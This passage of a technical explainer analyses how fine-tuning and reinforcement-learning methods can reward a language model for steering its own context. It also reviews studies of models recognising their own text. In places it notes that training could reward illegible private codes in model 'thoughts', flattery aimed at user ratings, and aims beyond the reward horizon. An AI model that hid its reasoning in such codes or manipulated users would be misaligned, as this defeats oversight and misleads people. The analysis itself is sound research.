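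The student can still learn to avoid bad contexts, even though no later score is passed back to an earlier token, because the teacher's probabilities already reflect where each token is likely to lead. In one example, the question involves ice cubes in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as plain arithmetic, ignoring that the ice melts. The teacher gives the lowest scores to the tokens that begin the misguided steps. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, which is predictable from those steps.

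With this method, Thinking Machines Lab raised a model with 8 billion weights from 60% to 70% on competition mathematics problems in about 150 training steps. The lab calls the score "unhackable" because a close match always means that the teacher considers the behaviour likely. The repetition loops in the MiniLLM experiments seem to contradict this, but the discount may explain the difference. With $\gamma = 0$, a student gains nothing by entering a loop unless the teacher would probably have entered it at the same point.

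Zhao and colleagues found a separate error in most implementations, which ignore that the score depends on the student's own weights. For the score above, this makes no difference on average, but for some other measures of distance it gives the wrong gradient. With two of those measures, accuracy on a tool-use task fell to 0%, and correcting the formula brought it to about 60%. The correction changes only how training treats the current token. It leaves the discount at zero, so it doesn't add an incentive to steer.

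### Fine-tuning on the model's own best samples

A developer can have a model write many solutions, keep the good ones and fine-tune the model on them. The first update of this fine-tuning is a reinforcement learning update, even though the method looks as harmless as training on demonstrations because it uses the ordinary teacher-forced loss on finished text.

Let $R(y)$ be 1 if a response passes the filter and 0 if it fails. For a given prompt, the model's success rate is

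$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(y)\right]$$

Since the gradient of a probability $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\ln p$, the success rate has the gradient

$$\nabla S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(y)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient for a reward of 0 or 1. Now suppose the current model, with weights $\theta_0$, writes the samples. Fine-tuning raises the average log probability of those that passed. In expectation, the direction of the first update is

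$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \ln p_{\theta_0}(y)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}}\left[R(y)\right]} = \frac{\nabla S(\theta_0)}{S(\theta_0)}$$

Fine-tuning a model on its own passing samples moves it in the same direction as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and only the step size differs. At a success rate of 50%, the fine-tuning step is twice as large. *STaR* (2022), which fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning whenever the answer is right, makes the same connection to policy gradients.

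All the credit comes from the filter, because without one $R$ would be 1 for every response, and the expected update would be zero since $\nabla \ln p_\theta(y)$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. With a filter, $w_t$ is 1 for every token of a passing response and 0 for every token of a failing one, so the weight on the first token depends on the last token.

The match is exact only for the first update, because later updates train a changed model on the old model's samples. If the developer keeps training until the model reproduces the passing samples exactly, the model in the maths example starts with "Let" 80% of the time, as it would after training on filtered human solutions. If the developer instead draws new samples each round, and the model gets no better at either algebra or trial and error, the share of solutions starting with "Let" rises to 94% after the second round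 and 98% after the third.

Keeping only the best of several sampled responses works in much the same way. For the first update, a response's reward is in effect the probability that it would score higher than the other samples.

### Preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has preferred one to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in 2023. If $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $p_0$ the model before DPO, the loss for one pair is

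$$-\ln \sigma(h), \qquad h = \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \beta \ln \frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}$$

where $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$ and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to $p_0$. Gradient descent then moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-h)\left[\sum_t \nabla \ln p_\theta(y^+_t \mid y^+_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla \ln p_\theta(y^-_t \mid y^-_{<t})\right]$$

All tokens in the preferred response get the same positive weight, and all tokens in the rejected one get the same negative weight. If both responses start with the same tokens, their terms cancel. The first token where the responses differ gets full credit for the preference, even if the judge based its choice only on the last line.

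The preference pairs for DPO usually exist before training, so the model doesn't write anything during training and its predictions can't change the text. DPO still teaches it to favour openings that lead to preferred endings, because the preference label compares whole responses. Training on text that someone else wrote can therefore still create an incentive to steer.

With enough data, and preferences that follow the statistical model behind DPO, DPO makes the probability of each response proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward implied by the preferences. The probability of an opening therefore becomes proportional to its probability under $p_0$ times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its continuations. In the maths example, if a right answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the probability of "Let" rises from 50% to 64%.

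### Reinforcement learning on final answers

Reinforcement learning on final answers is the clearest case of training that rewards a model for shaping its own context. The model writes a chain of reasoning and then an answer, and a program compares the answer with a key. Every token in the response gets the weight

$$w_t = R - b$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the model's average reward on the same problem. The program never grades the reasoning.

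After averaging over many samples, the credit for a token is

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid y_{\le t}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid y_{<t})$$

which is the change that the token makes to the probability of a right answer. At the start of the maths problem, that probability is 50%. After "Let" it is 80%, so "Let" has an average credit of +0.3 and "Try" has -0.3. A reasoning token can only earn credit by changing the text that follows. If a token leaves the probabilities of all later text unchanged, its average credit is zero, however true or well written it is.

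Credit assignment is much cruder within a single sample. If a long solution fails because of one arithmetic error, every correct step before it gets the same negative weight as the error. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the reward indicates that the answer was wrong but not where the mistake occurred. Training separates good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many attempts.

This incentive favours contexts in which the model is likely to answer correctly, whereas the one in the two-token example favours contexts where the next token is easy to predict. The two can overlap, since breaking a problem into small steps makes each step more predictable and the answer more often right. But training on correct answers also reinforces surprising ideas that solve the problem and discourages predictable text that ends in a wrong answer.

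An answer key also limits how much a model can gain by steering. The model can't improve its score by moving to an easier question, because the program still compares its answer with the key for the original one. A reward for overall quality doesn't have this limit, so if a judge scores stories, a model can raise its score by steering each story towards scenes the judge likes.

Some training objectives produce both kinds of gradient. Agarwal and colleagues combine on-policy distillation with a reward for the whole response. The reward gradient accounts for how the student's earlier tokens affect its later ones, so it can reinforce an opening because of what follows. The distillation gradient leaves out this effect and pulls the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

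### Reinforcement during pretraining

Some researchers have used reinforcement learning during pretraining. The model reads part of an ordinary document, writes a short "thought", and then predicts how the document continues. The document stays fixed, but the thought becomes part of the model's context, and training rewards the model for writing thoughts that improve its prediction.

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to write thoughts at many positions in a text. The reward for a thought is the log probability the model then gives to the next several true tokens, minus the average for other thoughts at the same position. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on web text raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 5.9% to 10.9%, without any training on those problems.

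*RLP* (2025) uses a similar reward, but compares the prediction with one that a slowly updated copy of the model makes without a thought. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the token predicted at the end of the thought matches the text and 0 otherwise.

In all three, a thought token earns credit through the prediction that follows it, so the model again has an incentive to shape its context, but only the thought. It can't change the document, so it can't make its task easier by moving the text towards a simple topic. In a causal diagram, there is now a path from the thought to the later loss, but still none from the thought to the training text.

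The thought doesn't have to make sense to people. Unlike the extra digits in the Fibonacci example, it can affect the next prediction, so training would reward a private code that helped with that prediction as much as it rewards clear reasoning.

The 0-or-1 reward also distorts the model's predictions. If the four probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are right, a model that samples its answer from them matches the text 33% of the time, while one that always answers "all" matches it 44% of the time and so gets more reward. The log-probability reward in *Quiet-STaR* and *RLP* doesn't have this effect, since for any given thought the true probabilities still have the best expected score. The bias towards "all" is not steering, because the reward doesn't depend on anything after that answer.

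### Where the credit stops

Every method above that gives credit for later results stops counting rewards at some point, which for a maths problem is the end of the answer. If an answer happened to make the next problem in the dataset easier, the gradient would contain no term for that benefit. A model can thus learn to choose the first word of a response for its effect on the last word without being rewarded for anything that happens after the response.

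The developer decides how far into the future rewards are counted. If training scores a whole conversation, an early message from the model can earn credit for a user reply that it provoked. If the reward is a rating of one response, training can favour flattery that the user likes immediately, but it gives no credit for the user returning the next day unless the developer also rewards return visits.

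Reinforcement learning can reward a model for how an early word affects the rest of its output, even if the model doesn't plan ahead. For example, it makes "Let" more likely as the first word of a solution because earlier samples that began with it tended to succeed. The model may be planning to use algebra, or may just have a habit of starting with that word, and both would earn the same reward on those problems.

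A model could still care about what happens after the last reward in the sum. If it gave up current reward to pursue such an aim, training would discourage the behaviour, as it discourages cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. If the aim didn't reduce reward during training, the gradient would neither strengthen nor remove it.

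## Whether models recognise and steer their own text

Several fine-tuning methods reward a model for shaping its own context, but that doesn't prove that trained models have learned to do it. In experiments, post-trained models were more confident when they continued their own text, and some could tell it apart from other text. Neither finding shows that models steer their own context. A model can be confident about a passage it knows someone else wrote, such as the Declaration of Independence. It can also recognise its own text without choosing any token for its effect on later context.

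A pretrained model would need to distinguish its own text from its training corpus to steer its future context without losing accuracy on that corpus. A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to steer without this ability.

### Confidence on self-written text

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models are about the next token in different texts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. However, web pages differ from chat replies in many ways besides who wrote them, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

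A fairer comparison used answers to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, from Llama and four other post-trained models (Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi). Llama read each answer as an assistant's turn in a chat, as a user's turn and as plain text. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. G. and Lindsey then repeated the comparison with each of the five models as the reader. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so Llama's result can't be explained just by its answers being unusually predictable.

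G. and Lindsey summarise their result as entropy being three to four times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. Their comparison by size doesn't fully support this. Among eleven post-trained models, the entropy gap grew steadily with size, from about zero at 2 billion weights to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. A gap of zero can't be a fourfold difference, though a gap of 0.3 nats can be, for example if the two entropies are 0.1 and 0.4 nats.

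The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all five models' answers. But the Llama answers came from the post-trained version, so the base model wasn't reading its own text. OLMo-3, a model with 32 billion weights, provides better evidence because its developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. G. and Lindsey had each checkpoint read its own answers and those of the five models above.

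| OLMo-3 checkpoint | Entropy on own text, as an assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, as a user's turn or plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same as on other text | About the same as on other text |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a wider margin |

The result for the base model is not conclusive either. A base model's answers are probably less regular than the polished answers of post-trained models, which could hide a small advantage the base model has on its own text. Comparing several base models with each other would be a better test.

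### Why training on other text is enough

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO make a model treat its own writing differently, even though they usually train on text that already exists. The model can probably do this just by becoming less certain after a token to which it gave a low probability, without identifying the author.

G. and Lindsey measured this reaction directly. They took a context where the model's next-token entropy was $H$, added one token, and recorded the entropy $H'$ at the next position. The token's surprise, $S$, is its log loss. They tried 20 tokens, from the most likely to much less likely ones, in each of 20 chat contexts and 50 passages of web text. The results roughly fit

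$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

where $a$ is how strongly the model reacts to unexpected surprise and $\beta$ is the change after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. The value of $a$ was similar for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model on both web text and chats. The value of $\beta$ was near zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after an ordinary token.

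When a model samples from its own probabilities, its average surprise equals its entropy, so the first term averages to zero. The model's surprise at another writer's tokens is usually higher. If $a$ is 0.2, $\beta$ is zero and the entropy is 1 nat, the model's own next token leaves the entropy unchanged on average, while another writer's token with a surprise of 1.5 nats raises it to 1.1 nats.

Base models react to surprise too, but their own text is full of moderately surprising tokens, so the reaction gives them little advantage there. Fine-tuning on demonstrations makes a model more confident about how assistants write. Its replies then contain fewer surprises, and because it already reacts to surprise, its entropy falls further. G. and Lindsey offer this explanation only as a possibility. If they are right, ordinary teacher forcing can produce the effect without crediting any token for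 its effect on later context.

They also tested whether surprise causes the change in entropy. They averaged the model's internal states after tokens of similar surprise, then pushed its states in other contexts towards one of these averages. Pushing towards low surprise reduced the output entropy, and pushing towards high surprise increased it. A similar test with states that track entropy itself changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. The tests used only eight to ten contexts per condition, and nobody yet knows how the model turns surprise into uncertainty.

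One finding does suggest something closer to recognition. In otherwise identical chats, the network represented surprise and entropy in almost unrelated directions depending on whether the assistant's turns were its own or another model's. The other model was a Qwen with only 3 billion parameters, though, so the difference might partly reflect writing quality.

### Entropy over longer texts

With $\beta$ near zero, the formula predicts that a base model's entropy will stay level when it samples at a temperature of 1. At lower temperatures, the entropy should fall because the sampled tokens are less surprising on average than those sampled at a temperature of 1. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the entropy is 1.21 nats, but a word drawn at a temperature of 0.5 has an average surprise of 1.02 nats.

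G. and Lindsey found this in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. Its entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at higher ones. The flat entropy seems to conflict with the rising entropy that Cao and colleagues measured in base models. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* reports results similar to theirs for GPT-2 and an older recurrent network.

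The flat curve is weaker evidence because it comes from 20 continuations, compared with 5,000 texts per dataset in Cao and colleagues' experiments. If the texts vary by a similar amount, its sampling error would be about 16 times as large, enough to hide a slow rise. There is also no human text to compare it with. Log loss on human text sometimes fell slightly in Cao and colleagues' data, so a flat entropy curve could still be rising relative to human text.

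Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that entropy usually fell during generation, even in base models. They report it as a branching factor, $e$ raised to the average entropy, which can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens. But at every step they kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. This removes many of the surprising tokens that would otherwise raise entropy, so the result doesn't contradict the rising curves.

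Yang and colleagues also replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued the text. The fall therefore seems to be a general effect of a model reading its own output under this sampling rule, and isn't evidence that the model chose tokens to cause it.

### Asking models who wrote a text

A model whose entropy is lower on its own text may still fail to identify that text when asked. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) summarises mixed results on this ability. Panickssery and colleagues found that models have some ability to recognise their own text and can become very good at it with fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability, because the models chose the answer they rated best.

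In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance when they had to name which of ten models had written a text. When asked whether they had written a text themselves, most rarely said yes. Most scored below 90% on this question, which is the score a model would get by always answering no if each of the ten models had written the same number of texts.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct did much better in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026). Given one-sentence summaries of news articles, it put the probability that it was the author at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for those written by people. But it gave about the same probability for summaries written by its base model as for its own, so it may only be recognising text that it could have written.

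The model also almost never identified famous passages, such as Shakespeare's, as its own, although it had memorised them and its predictions on them had very low entropy. It therefore doesn't recognise its own text by low entropy alone.

The model's answers also depended on the character it had been playing when it wrote the summary. Answering as its default assistant character, it gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the summaries it produced as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it produced as a pirate. The same weights produced both, so the model seems to recognise the default character's voice rather than the output of its weights.

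G. could also change these answers by pushing the model's internal states in a direction related to entropy. A strong push one way made the model label nearly every summary as its own, and a strong push the other way made it label almost none as its own, whether the model or a person had written them. The pushes changed how often the model labelled a text as its own but didn't make it better at distinguishing its summaries from those written by people.

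### Early choice of topic and inserted text

Post-trained models also tend to choose the same topic each time they answer a prompt that leaves the choice open. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight such prompts, for example to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. For every prompt, the post-trained model chose its favourite topic more often than the base model did and covered fewer topics overall. G. and Lindsey interpret this as the model committing to a topic before it writes the first word. The counts alone don't establish when the model commits, since a strong preference at the moment of naming the food would produce the same counts.

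The researchers then started the answer themselves with words such as "Haggis is". This opening fits a request to describe haggis, but may conflict with what the model would have chosen after an open-ended request to think of any food. For all eight topics, the post-trained model had higher entropy in the rest of its answer when the opening followed the open-ended request. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed down what it had to write about. One sentence in the paper reverses the result for the post-trained model, but the abstract, discussion and graph caption all match the version given here.

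In another experiment, researchers warned the model that they might have written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to judge at the end whether they had. On five topics where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict that someone had inserted text.

G. and Lindsey then replaced the model's stored internal states for the open question with those for the matching specific question, such as the request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When they made the same replacement after an answer the model had written entirely by itself, they could make it falsely report inserted text for all eight topics.

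The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model must compare the question with the answer when it gives its verdict. The part of the replacement along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect, while the rest had the full effect, so this kind of detection uses a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy.

G. and Lindsey describe the stored states as the model's intention, but those states also record the question. After the replacement, the model's context in effect contains a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about pizza, and any careful reader would suspect tampering. The experiment doesn't require the model to remember a plan of its own, and it doesn't test whether the model picks topics because they are easy to write about.

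### Recurring phrases

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to addressing steering. Li and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on human preferences, generating 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. Answers from a preference-trained model often shared long identical phrases in the same order, with varied wording in between. On average, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt. The base models' answers lacked this shared structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety of words.

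On their own text, the preference-trained models also gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On human text, they spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. They predicted nine collections of text, including chats with assistants, worse than their base models did, and further training on each collection did not close the gap.

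Li and colleagues argue that losing accuracy on human text may be an unavoidable result of learning to act. A system can't plan if its actions make no difference to what happens next, and a model that samples its own tokens adds randomness to its future context. Returning to familiar phrases keeps it in contexts where it can predict what it will write next. If training favours the phrases for that reason, the model is steering its own text, and it predicts human text less accurately as a result.

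The phrases could have a simpler explanation. People may prefer answers that make certain points in a certain order, and a model that learns to make those points will repeat itself whether or not the repetition helps it plan. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train models on preferences between equally good answers, some beginning with phrases that are easy to continue and others with phrases that are hard to continue.

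Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly teaches a model to choose words, such as "Sure", that lead to predictable text the base model could already write. They had a base model write answers but let a small post-trained model supply a single word whenever the base model was unsure. A few of these words, mostly near the beginning, made the base model's later text much more predictable.

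The training stages suggest that much of this apparent steering comes from imitation. In one series of checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor on a story-writing task from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then reduced it to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 87% of the total fall, measured in nats, even though it doesn't reward a token for its effect on later context. In a larger model from another series, DPO had a bigger effect than supervised fine-tuning.

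### Tests for steering

In 2022, two alignment researchers tried to detect steering in InstructGPT, an early family of post-trained models from OpenAI. Each prompt told the model to choose with equal probability between two statements, one harmless and one offensive or false. The statements had neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and the researchers recorded only the probability the model gave to each label.

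Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four InstructGPT models gave a higher probability to the label of the harmless statement. The base GPT-3 models gave the two labels nearly equal probabilities, as did the InstructGPT models when both statements were harmless or both were offensive. The prompts combined only about 32 pairs of statements with 25 templates, so they amounted to far fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

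The researchers concluded that their test could not show whether a model avoids a neutral label because of the text that would follow it. They had first assumed that this was the reason, but later realised that a model could also learn to avoid any label that appears next to offensive words, without taking account of what it would write next. They planned a follow-up comparing prompts where the model only has to give the label with prompts where it has to repeat the whole statement. A stronger bias in the second case would suggest that the later text matters.

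A critic objected that even this would be hard to interpret. If a prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, an accurate predictor will avoid labels that lead to offensive statements. Fine-tuning can have the same effect by teaching the model to predict what an inoffensive assistant would write, so the model may avoid a label simply because such an assistant would rarely choose it. Most InstructGPT models were also trained on their own highly rated samples, which does reward openings that lead to good endings. A bias in these models would therefore reveal little about pretraining.

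The same researchers suggested a test for base models that avoids this problem. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in a corpus, and in one case it is followed by a strange token and then a long string of the letter "a". An accurate model should give the strange token a probability of about 0.01% after "this". A steering model would give it a higher probability, because the string that comes after it is very easy to predict.

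Suppose a rare token leads to easy text that saves 100 nats of loss compared with ordinary text. If a model's first prediction were scored against the corpus, but its own sample then set the later context, it would minimise its total loss by giving that token a probability of 99%. Such strong steering would be obvious, but weak steering would be hard to distinguish from error because models often misjudge how often rare tokens occur. Researchers could compare rare tokens that lead to easy text with equally rare tokens that lead to hard text. Errors should affect both groups alike, while steering would raise the probabilities only in the first.

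A thorough test would also compare prefixes written by people with prefixes written by the model, in case the model steers only in its own text. Researchers would need a model whose training corpus they can search. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest is an informal trial in which the prompt allowed GPT-4 to output a random string, among other options, and it never did so in repeated attempts. That is weak evidence, because GPT-4 is post-trained and a random string is as hard to begin as to continue.

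### Base models that write about being language models

Some users of large base models report that the models, while continuing an ordinary text, begin to write as if they know that a language model is producing it. In a 2023 online discussion, one supporter of this claim argued that this can happen because generated text drifts away from human writing, which gives the model evidence about the author. Others doubted the claim and asked for reproducible examples. One person had seen the behaviour but wasn't allowed to share the outputs, and another said that a group was working on measurements. Someone later asked for the results but got no reply in that discussion.

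On prefixes from the corpus, pretraining penalises a model for claiming to be a language model unless the corpus contains such claims, as one sceptic argued. That penalty doesn't extend to prefixes unlike any the model has seen, and corpora now include text about language models. If a passage has accumulated the mistakes typical of machine writing, "a language model wrote this" may be the most accurate continuation.

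A base model could therefore recognise machine-written text as part of ordinary prediction. This would give it the information it needs to steer only in its own text, but the reports don't suggest that any model used the information that way. Researchers could test for this by checking whether a base model gives tokens with easy continuations more probability in passages where it has begun to write about being a language model than it does elsewhere.
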